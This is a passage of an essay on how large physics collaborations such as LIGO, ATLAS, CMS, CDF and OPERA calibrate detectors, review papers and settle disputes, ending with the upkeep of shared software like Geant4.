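ATLAS planned to spend 2.354 million francs of its shared budget on core computing in each year from 2023 to 2027, and CMS planned to spend 1.964 million. Neither amount rises with pay, so a steady budget can hide a decline in the work it funds. The upkeep budget also does not replace the research grants whose end reduced ATLAS's computing staff.

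## Getting calibration done and trusted

Even a fully funded and staffed detector produces only electrical signals until somebody calibrates it. Every result from LIGO, ATLAS and CMS depends on that work, though the announcements seldom mention it. Taking more data doesn't correct a bad calibration, because a scale that reads 3 per cent low will do so in every measurement.

### LIGO's reference push

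LIGO measures strain, the change in the difference between the lengths of its two four-kilometre arms, divided by the length of an arm. To calibrate it, staff move a mirror by a known distance and see what the detector records. *Toward Low-Latency, High-Fidelity Calibration of the LIGO Detectors with Enhanced Monitoring Tools* (Wade, Betzwieser and colleagues, 2025) describes the photon calibrator they use for this, a separate laser that shines on the mirror at the end of each arm. Light pushes on whatever reflects it, so varying the laser's power moves the mirror by an amount that staff can calculate. If the power rises and falls by one watt 50 times a second, the 40-kilogram mirror swings about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres either way, roughly the width of a proton.

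The calculation can be no more accurate than the measurement of the laser's power. Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues (2026), in *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards*, traced that measurement to the national standards institutes of the United States and Germany. During LIGO's fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025, two portable power sensors circulated among the institutes and the LIGO and Virgo teams, who compared them with their own reference sensors. The institutes' measurements agreed to within about 0.2 per cent. A similar comparison before an earlier run had revealed an error of about 4 per cent between LIGO and Virgo.

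With these standards, LIGO knew the mirror's motion to within 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.72 per cent in its first two runs. It also checks its clocks against GPS receivers and an atomic clock, which agree to within a millionth of a second. These checks matter because a timing fault can look like a discovery. In 2011, one made neutrinos in the OPERA experiment appear to travel faster than light.

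### The response model and its errors

The mirror's motion doesn't appear directly in LIGO's output. A control system constantly pushes the mirrors back to keep the laser light resonating in the arms, so the recorded signal is only the part of the motion that the control system hasn't cancelled. The calibration team therefore builds a model of the detector's response, R, which turns the recorded signal d into strain h at each frequency f:

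h(f) = R(f) × d(f) / L

Here L is the length of an arm. R combines the light sensor's sensitivity to a change in length with the strength of the control system's push. The team can measure R in full only during breaks in observing. Between breaks, the photon calibrators keep pushing at a few fixed frequencies, and software compares the known push with the model's strain output.

The team expresses the error as the true response divided by the modelled one. If this ratio is 1.03 at 100 hertz, the true strain there is 3 per cent larger than the value in the data. The strain from two merging black holes is inversely proportional to their distance, so if the ratio were 1.03 at every frequency, an analyst who ignored it would place them about 3 per cent too far away.

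In the fourth run LIGO estimated the ratio every hour. LIGO's *README for calibration uncertainty files* describes the resulting tables, one per detector per hour, with a row for each frequency. Each row gives the best estimate, with lower and upper bounds, of the error in the strain's size and in its phase, meaning how far the recorded wave runs ahead of or behind the true one. LIGO leaves the errors it knows about in the data, so anyone analysing a signal has to apply the table for the nearest hour. The team made no hourly tables for four days of test data from April 2024, and instead published a flat allowance of 20 per cent for the Hanford detector and 10 per cent for Livingston.

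In normal running the uncertainties were much smaller. *GW240925 and GW250207* (2026), a paper on two unusually loud signals, reports uncertainties at Livingston of no more than about 2 per cent in size and 2 degrees in phase between 20 and 2,000 hertz. *Updated Upper Limits on the Isotropic Gravitational-Wave Background* (2026) gives higher worst-case values, with maxima of 4.7 and 4.0 per cent for the two LIGO detectors between April 2024 and January 2025. In the next few months Hanford's maximum reached 13.3 per cent, while Livingston's was 1.9 per cent. Hanford's came down later in the run, after the team added measurements at high frequencies.

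The photon calibrators account for little of this. Wade and colleagues say the limit comes from how the team models the detector, which keeps changing. For example, the mirrors warm up and distort for one and a half to two hours after each restart, and the model can't yet track these changes in real time. Errors below 10 per cent have not stopped LIGO from finding signals, because a small calibration error barely affects a search. It affects measurements of the source more, and the team is aiming for 1 per cent and 1 degree in the next run.

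### Review and release

In the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, a Calibration Working Group is responsible for calibration. Under the collaboration's 2023 policies, the group's main product is the calibrated data from each run, with error estimates. Members must present any paper on calibration research to the group before it goes to the Editorial Board, which may allow a short author list.

Before the fourth run, LIGO recalibrated its data months after taking them and used the later version for published results. In the fourth run, it kept the calibration that software produces within seconds as the final version, and recalibrated only where the team knew of a serious error, such as one above roughly 10 per cent in size or 10 degrees in phase. About two of the first 20 months of data needed recalibrating. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) gives the reasons: software had failed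 to remove the hum of the mains electricity at both sites, the model had not fully captured a change to Hanford's optics, and Hanford had been miscalibrated for about two hours.

LIGO labels the original version C00 and the recalibrated version C01. It combines them in a single set, AR01, so that every analysis can start from the same numbers. A search team has little choice but to use them, since it has no response model of its own. With the new system, people don't have to repeat demanding analyses when a second version arrives. But reviewing and certifying the calibration still takes weeks to months, so scientists work with the data in the meantime.

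### When Hanford's calibration was wrong

One of the loud signals arrived during those two hours, on 25 September 2024. A setting in Hanford's control system no longer matched the value in the calibration model, so the strain was wrong by up to 20 per cent. The cause was easy to identify, and the team could correct the data. The team could also test a new method. General relativity predicts the shape of a wave from merging black holes, so a loud enough wave can be used to work out how the detector has distorted it. The error inferred this way agreed with the one measured with the photon calibrators.

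The team needed the new method on 7 February 2025, when an even louder signal came while Hanford was still settling after a restart. The working group does not promise reliable calibration outside observing periods, and nobody had a usable measurement. Calibrating Hanford from the signal itself shrank the region that could contain the source from about 2 million cubic megaparsecs to about 50,000. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years.) When the team instead assumed perfect calibration, the miscalibration produced a stronger hint that the black holes' orbit was wobbling. The method assumes general relativity is right, so a signal used for calibration is a less independent test of the theory.

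Comparing the two methods for the September signal also revealed a mistake that had gone unnoticed through three observing runs. The software that works out a source's properties applies the calibration error to the predicted wave, not to the data, so it needs the reciprocal of the ratio that the calibration team supplies. For LIGO's data from those runs, analysts had entered the ratio itself. If the calibration team reported that the true strain was 2 per cent larger than recorded, the software should have made the predicted wave 2 per cent smaller to match the data, but it made the wave 2 per cent larger. Analysts had handled Virgo's data correctly.

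The mistake did little damage because the reported errors had mostly been close to zero. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), on the methods behind the previous catalogue, found that correcting it typically changed the results for a signal by no more than the random variation of the calculation, though the mistake might still bias studies that combine many signals. *Correcting misspecification of calibration uncertainties in gravitational-wave data analysis with efficient reweighting* (2025) offers a way to correct old results without rerunning the full analysis, and found that no earlier conclusion changed significantly. The largest shift was in the sky position of the first gravitational wave LIGO detected.

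### Performance groups at the LHC

A LIGO detector has one main output to calibrate, while ATLAS and CMS must calibrate every kind of particle they record, and hundreds of analyses use the corrections. ATLAS and CMS give this job to standing groups, separate from the groups that study physics topics. ATLAS calls them combined performance groups and CMS calls them physics object groups. One looks after muons, for example, another electrons and photons, and another jets. ATLAS chooses conveners for its combined performance groups in the same way as for its physics groups (ATLAS, 2020).

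The muon group relies on particles whose mass physicists already know. The Z boson, for example, has a mass of 91.19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and can decay into two muons, whose momenta the group uses to calculate the Z's mass. If the calculated masses peak at 91.10 GeV, the measured momenta are about 0.1 per cent too low, and the group multiplies them by 1.001. In practice the correction depends on the muon's direction and momentum. Electrons allow a similar method. Jets are harder to calibrate because they contain many particles and leak energy, so physicists look for collisions in which a jet recoils against a photon, whose energy the detector measures well.

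Each group issues its corrections, with uncertainties, for a particular period of data and version of the software. Analysis teams normally have to use the current set, and a team that wants a different one must justify it to the performance group and the internal reviewers. The rule saves work and also makes it possible to combine results. If two measurements used the same jet correction, an error in it moves both in the same direction, and the people combining them can allow for that. If each team had made its own correction, nobody could easily tell how far the errors were related.

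The standard set of calibrations is good enough for most analyses, but the CMS team that measured the W boson's mass had to build a dedicated muon calibration.

### The mass of the W boson

The W boson carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, uses other measured quantities to predict that the W boson's mass is about 80,353 megaelectronvolts (MeV), give or take 6. A measured mass that clearly differs from this prediction could be a sign of undiscovered particles.

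In 2022 the CDF collaboration, which had run a detector at the Tevatron collider near Chicago until 2011, reported a W boson mass of 80,433.5 MeV with an uncertainty of 9.4 MeV. *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* (2025) says this is about seven standard deviations from the prediction. Particle physicists usually require five for a discovery. The other values below come from *Modeling Uncertainties on the Z Boson Background* (2025), which compares the measurements.

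| Measurement | Mass (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, earlier result | 80,387 | 19 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS, first analysis of 2011 data | 80,370 | 19 |
| ATLAS, second analysis of the same data | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |
| Standard Model prediction | 80,353 | 6 |

If the CMS and CDF uncertainties are independent, the two results differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. At least one of them must be wrong by far more than its stated uncertainty. The ATLAS and CMS results agree with each other.

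Calibration matters so much here because a W decays into a muon and a neutrino, and the neutrino escapes. Physicists therefore cannot calculate the mass from all the decay products, as they do for the Z, and have to infer it from the distribution of the muons' momenta. An error of 0.01 per cent in the momentum scale shifts the measured mass by about 8 MeV, so an error of only 0.09 per cent would be enough to produce the 73 MeV difference between CDF and CMS.

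CMS measured the W boson's mass using 117 million W decays recorded in 2016. The result came eight years after the collisions, though not all of that time went into calibration. According to *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), the team calibrated its muons on the J/psi, a much lighter particle that decays into two muons. It had not used the Z for this, so it could use the Z as a test. The team measured the Z's mass from both muons, then again after treating one of them as if it were an invisible neutrino, and checked both results against the known value. The muon calibration was still one of the two largest sources of uncertainty, along with the distribution of momentum among the particles inside the proton.

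The reference value for the Z's mass comes from LEP, the collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) points out that most of the value's uncertainty comes from how well LEP's physicists could calibrate the energy of the beams. CMS has since measured the Z's mass as a by-product of its work on the W, but the paper leaves that figure out until someone has assessed its systematic errors.

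No one yet knows what, if anything, went wrong at CDF. CDF also used J/psi decays to calibrate its muons and the Z to check them, so this kind of method doesn't guarantee a correct result. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) traces the difference between CDF's earlier and later results mainly to decays into muons, and suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data may resolve it. The muon calibration is therefore an obvious possible cause, but the data selection or the theoretical modelling could also be responsible.

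A joint working group of the LHC and Tevatron experiments left CDF's value out of its May 2026 average. With CDF included, chance would produce disagreement this large only about six times in 10,000 if all the stated uncertainties were right. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025), a review, also uses an average without CDF, whereas *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* keeps CDF's value to explore what it would imply if later measurements confirmed it. Within ATLAS or CMS, a performance group and the internal reviewers could have questioned the calibration before publication. No body has that authority over all the experiments, and the working group can only decide what goes into its own average.

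### Keeping the work going

When everyone has to use the same version, they all share any mistake in it. The mix-up over the reciprocal reached the catalogues from three observing runs because the analyses shared a convention, and a fault in a test suite that every AI company had to use would spread in the same way. The calibration team and the analysts had each used a convention consistently, but nobody had checked that the two matched. LIGO's rule that the working group reviews calibration papers would not have caught this, because the mistake was in how other people used the group's numbers.

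Correcting a shared product also takes longer than releasing it. *GWTC-4.0* (2026), on tests of general relativity, lists which older results had been rerun or reweighted and which still used the incorrect calibration, pending a later update. Some software for studying the final black hole could not account for calibration uncertainty at all. Readers can tell from a version number which data an analysis used, but LIGO still depends on each team to apply the error tables correctly.

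The people who do this work get some credit through papers of their own. The paper by Wade and colleagues has 11 authors, and its acknowledgements list 27 other people who have contributed to LIGO's calibration over the years. The paper on power standards has 15 authors, including staff of the American and German institutes. Two of the 15 had support from the LSC Fellows programme, which brings members of the collaboration to the observatories for at least three months. Calibration needs people on site for that long, and LIGO's weekly quota of hours alone would not provide them.

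Independent checks may be cut to save resources even when they work. For the next observing run, Bhattacharjee and colleagues plan to have only one institute calibrate the portable sensors, because the two institutes agreed so well and the loop used a lot of resources. That is reasonable while the standards stay stable, but an error that develops at the remaining institute would pass to LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA. The measurements at LIGO and Virgo already vary more than their known uncertainties can explain. A different kind of reference could replace the lost check. Virgo's Newtonian calibrator moves a mirror with the changing gravity of rotating masses, and Wade and colleagues report that it gives the size of the motion to within 0.17 per cent. LIGO has installed a prototype at Hanford but did not use it as a reference in the fourth run.

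## Checking results and settling disputes

Every LIGO paper that used the inverted calibration ratio had passed internal review, as had CDF's paper on the mass of the W boson. Large collaborations check each result several times before outsiders see it, because most of the people who sign a paper have to take it on trust. They also need a way to decide what to do when some members think a result is wrong or premature, or refuse to share a byline with a particular institute.

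### From analysis team to journal

CMS members who want to measure something first propose it to the conveners of a working group. If the conveners agree, the topic goes into a database that shows every member which analyses are under way and who is doing them, so that others can join. The team reports to the working group until the conveners think the analysis is ready for a "pre-approval" meeting, and the whole collaboration must be able to read it at least a week before that meeting. According to a 2011 account by the CMS Collaboration, these discussions can get heated, perhaps because people want any paper with their name on it to be watertight.

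An Analysis Review Committee, typically of three people, then reviews the analysis. The physics coordinator and the chair of the Publications Committee appoint its members, who question the team and may ask for changes. CMS announces the team's approval talk two weeks ahead and freezes the documentation that day, so that everyone reads the version the speaker will defend. After the talk, the committee either approves the analysis or asks for more work.

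CMS checks the text separately. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on a draft. The committee, the authors and others then go through the whole paper at a "final reading", where the Publications Committee approves it. If the physics has passed but the paper isn't ready, CMS can release a short summary in time for a conference.

ATLAS gives more of the responsibility to one person. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes an editorial board that forms at the start of an analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing. The draft goes to the whole collaboration twice. Comments are discussed at a meeting after the first circulation, and the text is closed to further editing at a meeting after the second. The chair of the publication committee then signs off, followed by the spokesperson,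 who is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of every ATLAS result.

LIGO separates the people who check the numbers from the people who check the writing. Under the 2023 policies of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the analysis reviewers must confirm that every plot and table has a declared source. If a program produced a plot, they rerun it to see whether it produces the same plot. They also check that the code is correct and documented, and that it does what its authors claim. Each reviewer signs off individually.

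The Editorial Board looks at balance, clarity, citations and consistency with earlier papers. Its reviewers grade their comments in four steps, "we suggest", "we recommend", "we urge" and "we insist", and must confer with each other before using the last two. This helps drafting teams tell preferences from demands. Anyone who privately asks for a significant change must also record it in the paper's public list of issues, so that senior members can't push changes through by private email.

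ALICE, which studies collisions of heavy nuclei at the same collider as ATLAS and CMS, uses a rota to assign reviewers from outside each analysis. Three to five institutes have to review each paper during the first collaboration-wide round (ALICE, 2021). This helps because, with open comment, 2,000 people may each assume that somebody else has read the draft.

| Collaboration | Who reviews | Fixed periods | Final internal approval |
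|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Review committee, usually of three | One week before pre-approval, two weeks before the approval talk | Publications Committee |
| ALICE | Review committee, an editorial board member, three to five institutes | One week for the board, then rounds of two weeks and one week | Authors, review committee and editorial board agree |
| LIGO | Analysis reviewers and Editorial Board | Three circulations of at least a week each, and a week for the Management Team | Management Team, before the last circulation |

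For ALICE and LIGO, the fixed periods add up to about four weeks, so most of a paper's time in review must go into the stages without a time limit, when the team answers questions or redoes work. ALICE lists the length of its first internal review as "variable".

Papers from experiments at CERN also need the laboratory's permission. CERN's *EP publishing policy* requires a week's notice before submission, and if the laboratory doesn't reply in that time, the authors may go ahead. CERN doesn't normally expect to referee papers from large collaborations again, so in practice the journal's referees are the first outsiders to examine them. The CMS Collaboration says most of its papers pass journal review without major changes.

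### Blind analysis and a false signal

Reviewers can rerun a program, but they can't easily tell whether the team kept adjusting it until the answer looked right. Suppose a team is looking for a new particle, which would appear as a small bump in a graph, and has to decide which collisions to keep. If its members can see the bump grow or shrink with each decision, they may stop adjusting when it looks most impressive, without intending to cheat.

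In a blind analysis, the team makes these decisions without seeing the answer. For a search, the software hides the part of the graph where the bump might be. For a measurement, it can add a secret number to the result. If the measured mass of the W boson were 80,360 MeV and the secret number 37, the team would see 80,397 and could learn nothing by comparing that with the theory. Once the team and its reviewers have fixed the method, they remove the secret number and report the result, whatever it is.

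*Challenges for early discovery in ATLAS and CMS* (2007), written a year before the Large Hadron Collider started up, mentions arguments within ATLAS over whether blinding was feasible. It also predicts strong pressure for early results. A team with a new detector has to look at a lot of data to learn how the detector behaves, which makes it harder to hide any of it. By 2012, however, CMS was able to hide the region where it expected the Higgs boson until the analysts had settled their methods.

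Blinding keeps analysts' hopes from biasing a result, but it doesn't protect against a faulty instrument. Neither does the convention that a discovery needs five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong only about once in 3.5 million tries, but an undetected equipment fault can produce one every time. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) suggests that long author lists may help explain why the field is so strict, since thousands of people who didn't do the analysis would share the embarrassment of a false claim.

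LIGO tested its whole chain of checks with a hardware injection, a fake signal that only a few people knew about. Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not when or whether it had. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in the LIGO detectors and a weaker one in Virgo. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so members called it the Big Dog.

The analysts spent about six months on the signal. They estimated that noise would imitate one like it less than once in 7,000 years, then wrote a paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves and took it through internal review. In March 2011, at a collaboration meeting in California, the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

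The exercise showed that the collaboration could find a real signal and agree on a paper about it. In an earlier test, in September 2007, analysts had noticed the injected signal but judged the evidence too weak to claim a detection. People who had spent half a year on the Big Dog, a fake signal, could reasonably complain about the time it took, but the practice probably helped in September 2015, when the first real wave arrived. LIGO announced that discovery five months later.

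Injecting a fake signal mainly tests whether a collaboration would miss or mishandle a real one. It is a much weaker test of whether reviewers would catch a false discovery, because the injected wave behaves just as a real one would. Testing reviewers for that would require planting a fault, such as a wrong cable delay, and seeing whether anyone noticed.

### Who decides when members disagree

LIGO's 2023 policies set out steps for resolving disagreements, in a section still marked "under development". Each working group or committee makes decisions in its own way. If its members can't agree, its chairs ask the chair of their division for help. If that fails, the spokesperson discusses the matter with the Management Team and decides. When a solution would require a new policy, the spokesperson asks the council to consider it.

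The Management Team tries to reach consensus, which LIGO defines as every member either agreeing or being willing to set disagreement aside. If that fails, the team decides by simple majority vote. The council's regular meetings last only an hour, so for contentious topics its chair may call a separate meeting of the main parties to work out a compromise.

The bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, as amended in 2024, make the spokesperson responsible for resolving deadlocks on any issue. The spokesperson also appoints the division chairs and the members of the Editorial Board, but the council elects the spokesperson for two years at a time and can remove one by a two-thirds majority. Each group gets one council member for every five full-time researchers' worth of LIGO work, rounded up, so a group that contributes the work of 12 people gets three.

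CMS relies more on committees. Under its 2015 constitution, the Publications Committee settles conflicts between a paper's authors and its internal reviewers, then reports to the collaboration board. If the board cannot reach consensus, it sets a date for a decision, circulates the arguments in writing and votes at a later meeting, usually by simple majority. The delay gives members time to consult their institutes, and the written arguments help those who missed the discussion. In extraordinary cases, the CMS spokesperson and board chair may tell a journal that the collaboration does not endorse a submitted paper.

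LIGO members post objections to a paper in its list of issues. The drafting team first tries to resolve them, if necessary by inviting the people concerned to a meeting. If that doesn't work, the chairs of the analysis group step in, and the drafting team records the outcome where everyone can read it. When a small group of members writes its own paper and cannot agree with the internal reviewers, the spokesperson decides or puts the question to a vote.

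Those small papers cause many of LIGO's most contentious publication disputes. Members who know about a gravitational wave before its release may want to write up their own interpretation, and worry that outsiders will publish first once the data are public. By default they have to wait until the collaboration's paper is out. The group that studies merging black holes and neutron stars also requires them to start the analysis, or repeat it, from the public data. LIGO explains that members working to a deadline on the shared paper find it discouraging to see colleagues use the same private knowledge for personal credit. The rule is fairer to those members, but it leaves people writing their own papers less time to compete with outsiders.

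Complaints about authorship follow the separate route described earlier, through the group's own leader and the membership committee to the spokesperson. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Publication and Presentation Policy* (2018) adds that the spokesperson should consult the executive committee and the directors of the LIGO Laboratory on these conflicts.

LIGO has a separate procedure for misconduct. Members can talk confidentially to an ombuds office, which gives informal advice on disputes, or make a formal complaint. The Standards and Conduct Committee investigates questions that members bring to it and can refer them to the council. A member facing expulsion may send the council a written statement before it votes. If two-thirds of the votes are for expulsion, the member loses all authorship rights.

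In CMS, the spokesperson first refers a serious breach of the rules to the leader of the member's group, who is expected to deal with it. If the problem continues, the spokesperson takes it to the board. This suits a collaboration that employs none of its scientists, but a complaint against a group leader's favoured colleague may not get far at the first stage.

### The muons that a third of CDF would not sign for

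In 2008 about 600 people belonged to CDF. One team, led by Paolo Giromini, had found collisions in which muons seemed to start outside the beam pipe, more than 1.5 centimetres from the beam. Familiar particles seldom travel that far before they decay. Out of some 300,000 such events, about 70,000 contained more muons than expected. The team called them "ghost" events.

According to Physics World's *Fermilab ‘ghosts’ hint at new particles* (2008), the team showed its results to the CDF collaboration in July. CDF's reviewers made the team remove some wording about possible explanations. The paper appeared at the end of October and described the events without claiming a discovery. Almost a third of the members, including some entire university groups, kept their names off it. Many of them thought it was too early to publish. The Oxford group wanted CDF to finish its own studies of ordinary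 explanations before anyone drew conclusions.

CDF applied its usual rule, which let members decline to sign the paper but not block it. Readers could see that nearly 200 names were missing, which was a clear warning, but the author list didn't give anyone's reasons. Mark Lancaster, a physicist at University College London, had withdrawn his name but still approved of getting the result out so that others could check it. CDF's co-spokesperson, Jacobo Konigsberg, called the affair "a nice discourse" overall.

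The internal review kept speculation out of CDF's paper but not out of public discussion. Two days after the paper appeared, Giromini and six colleagues released their own paper suggesting three new particles. Theorists then showed that light particles of that kind would send the muons out over much wider angles than CDF had measured. The press also read more into CDF's paper than its text supported. Physics Today's *At Tevatron, spectral particles spook Fermilab physicists* (2008) repeated a report from *Nature* that a third of the members were refusing to sign a paper "purporting its discovery".

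Independent analyses did not confirm the signal, and neither did DZero, the other large experiment at the same collider. Tommaso Dorigo, a physicist and former CDF member, recalls in Science 2.0's *The Multimuon Analysis* that physicists eventually attributed it to the experiment's inability to fully understand its muon signals. The members who waited were right about the physics, but releasing the data was still useful because DZero could look for the same effect with a different detector.

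### A leaked ATLAS memo

In April 2011 an anonymous commenter on a physics blog posted the summary of an internal ATLAS note. In it, four physicists from the University of Wisconsin reported extra pairs of photons at a mass of about 115 GeV and interpreted them as a Higgs boson. The rate was about 30 times what the Standard Model predicted. The note had not been through any of the stages described above. ATLAS members can write such notes about work in progress so that colleagues can criticise it.

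The story reached newspapers within days. CERN and ATLAS could only say that nobody had reviewed the claim, because the rules did not let them discuss it as an ATLAS result. In May, ATLAS released a reviewed analysis of a larger dataset, which showed no such excess. The Higgs boson that ATLAS and CMS announced the following year has a mass of about 125 GeV.

The leaker broke the confidentiality rule, but the internal procedure otherwise worked. Four people made a bold claim, and others tested it and rejected it within weeks. The leak mainly damaged trust among members, who are less likely to write down a rough idea if they expect leaks. The episode helps explain why ATLAS resists publishing its notes, though a hiring committee would want to see only the finished notes behind published papers.

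### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos that CERN sent through 730 kilometres of rock. In September 2011 its team of about 160 people announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Given the stated uncertainties, this was a six-standard-deviation effect, and if real it would have contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity.

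The analysts had worked blind, using outdated values for the timing system's delays until they had settled their method, so that they could not steer towards an answer. They then checked for months and found no mistake. OPERA's leaders presented the result as an anomaly they could not explain and asked other physicists to examine it. Around 15 members did not sign the paper because they thought it needed more checks first.

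CERN then sent much shorter pulses, which made it easier to match each neutrino to its departure time, and OPERA got the same answer. This second test ruled out an error in the statistical treatment of the longer pulses, but it could not reveal a fault in the clock system, which both measurements used.

In February 2012 OPERA reported two faults. An optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver had not been fully connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos look early. A clock in the detector was also running slightly fast, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Together the faults accounted for nearly all of the 60-nanosecond discrepancy. In March, ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within its uncertainty.

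Later that month, representatives of OPERA's institutes voted on a motion of no confidence in the leadership. A narrow majority supported it, but removing anyone required two-thirds. The spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned on 30 March. The collaboration published a corrected measurement that agreed with relativity.

OPERA suffered much more from its claim than CDF had from its ghost muons, although CDF's paper had lost a larger share of its authors. OPERA's claim was far more sensational, and its leaders had announced it at a televised seminar. The members who wanted to wait had a strong case, since a physical inspection of the timing chain found the problem within months. But OPERA had already checked for a long time without finding it, and public attention brought new tests that the collaboration could not have arranged alone. A sensible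 rule might have required people from outside the team to remeasure every delay before the seminar. LIGO's instruction to trace each number to its source is similar, but it was written for code and plots rather than cables.

### Russian and Belarusian institutes

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some members of the LHC collaborations objected to signing papers alongside Russian and Belarusian institutes. The heads of many Russian universities had signed a public letter in support of the war. Other members answered that individual scientists were not responsible for their government or the head of their university, and that some had taken risks to oppose the invasion.

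The collaborations could not agree on how to list these institutes. From March 2022 until early 2023, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb posted preprints under the collaboration's name, without the usual list of people and institutes, and held back the final versions from journals. At ATLAS's earlier rate of about seven papers a month, the deadlock would have delayed about 75 papers from ATLAS alone.

Under the eventual compromise, scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutes stayed on the author lists, but the papers did not name their institutes or countries. Instead, a generic line described each scientist as affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN. Readers and employers could still link the scientists to their work through their personal identifiers.

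No authorship rule covered this dispute, because nobody doubted that the scientists had earned authorship. CMS's constitution would have let the board break the deadlock by setting a date and voting. But a 55 per cent majority would have left hundreds of people unwilling to sign, and any decision also affected governments that paid for the experiments. The collaborations chose to wait for wording that nearly everyone could accept. Much of the harm from the delay fell on younger members, whose new preprints did not carry their names for most of a year.

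CERN's agreement with Belarus expired in June 2024, and its agreement with Russia expired at the end of November. Members from the affected institutes could no longer take part unless they had moved to an institute elsewhere. Later papers still list some authors under an institute "formerly" covered by an agreement, probably because CMS normally lets authors sign for a year after they leave. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, and some Ukrainian scientists objected to that too.

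### Does the checking justify the delay?

Physicists have complained about slow internal review for decades. The designers of *Quaero*, a program for automating analyses, illustrated the problem with an invented timeline that starts in January 2002. A theorist has an idea, a student spends more than a year on it, and the collaboration then reviews the work "at an unprecedented clip", in three months. The designers described the whole timeline as a little quicker than average.

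People still make this complaint. In June 2026, *Analysis Review Process Proposal and Discussion* (Armstrong, 2026) proposed changes to the review in CLAS, the collaboration at Jefferson Lab. Members had raised problems at their previous meeting, including how long the analysis committees took to respond.

A conference deadline can get results out faster, but it also means that many analyses arrive together and the same experienced people have to review them in the same few weeks. Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition* describes the run-up to a large conference in Chicago that opened on 4 August 2016. CMS wanted the review committees' agreement by 15 July and final approvals by 22 July.

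The effect on unusual methods is harder to measure. ATLAS has conceded that its long approval process may discourage people from trying them, and LIGO's rules show how that can happen. LIGO expects any method used in a collaboration paper to have passed review already. If it hasn't, reviewers must check the method and the results together, which LIGO advises against. A team with a new method therefore needs two reviews instead of one. The extra review is reasonable for a discovery, but it favours established methods whenever time is short.

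Students can get around this at LIGO, which allows a doctoral thesis to include results that the collaboration has not reviewed if it carries a disclaimer and does not announce an unpublished detection. This at least lets new ideas get into print, though few people read theses.

*Undiscovering Quark-gluon Plasma* (2026), by a critic of heavy-ion collision research, argues that the structure of large collaborations discourages independent thought. It describes any large collaboration as a pyramid in which, whatever the formal rules, a few senior people are in charge and many others, often students, must submit to authority. This description fits the appointments in LIGO's bylaws better than the elections, and it doesn't fit CDF in 2008, when entire university groups publicly declined to support a result. But a student would find it much harder to leave her name off a paper if her supervisor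 believes the result, and the rules give her little protection.

*The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), by scientists planning an upgrade to the network that made the first images of black holes, notes that politicians and lobbyists can use a lack of consensus to undermine scientific findings. It also warns against consensus that leaders enforce, and recommends procedures that don't suppress dissent too early. Physics collaborations allow plenty of internal dissent, but most of it disappears from the published paper. A short public statement by members who decline to sign would preserve more of it than leaving their names off the paper does.

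There is good evidence that the checking catches mistakes, though most of it is anecdotal. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* describes one example. The team had easily answered its reviewers' questions before it sent the draft to the collaboration. Comments from colleagues who were not experts in the subject then showed that readers could draw a misleading conclusion the team had never considered. The team rewrote the paper and went through another month of review. Specialists might never have noticed the problem, because they already knew what the result meant.

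Errors that reviewers catch usually stay private, so outsiders know about OPERA's cable but not about the faulty analyses that never left a working group. No collaboration appears to publish a count of what review catches. Such a count would need only a few categories, such as analyses whose results changed after review, those where only the text changed, and those that were dropped. Counting them at each stage of review would show which stage finds the most mistakes and whether the slowest one finds enough to justify the delay.

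Some delays happen only because drafts are waiting for someone to read them. LIGO limits this for its members' smaller papers by asking reviewers to respond within seven days and requiring them to finish within 14. Reviewers who want to see a revised version get three days. CERN's rule that silence counts as permission goes further, but it would be risky inside a collaboration, where the busiest reviewer may also be the only one who understands the detector.

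## Physics software that anyone may use

ATLAS can withhold its data and its author list from people who do no service work. Physicists who maintain shared simulation software cannot require this work from users, because anyone may download the program and publish results made with it without contributing. Free scientific software is therefore a closer precedent for evaluation suites and interpretability libraries than a detector like ATLAS is. Geant4, a particle physics program, and Astropy, an astronomy library, have each lasted more than a decade under these conditions. Laboratories and institutes supply Geant4's labour under a written agreement, while volunteers started Astropy and looked for money later.

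### Who keeps Geant4 running

Geant4 simulates what happens when particles pass through matter. A user describes the shapes and materials of a detector and starts a simulated particle. The program moves the particle a short distance at a time and uses random numbers, weighted by known probabilities, to decide whether it scatters, loses energy or creates new particles. The program then follows those new particles too. After many thousands of runs, physicists know what signals to expect from the real detector. The same program can estimate the radiation dose to a tumour or a satellite's electronics. Researchers have also used it in archaeology since its release in 1998, according to Basaglia, Bell and colleagues (2024) in *Geant4*.

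Under Geant4's *Collaboration Agreement* (2005), members are the individuals who develop and maintain the program, and they confirm their membership every year. Institutions take part as "signing parties" that promise expertise, labour or money. The agreement has "no force in law" and renews automatically every three years.

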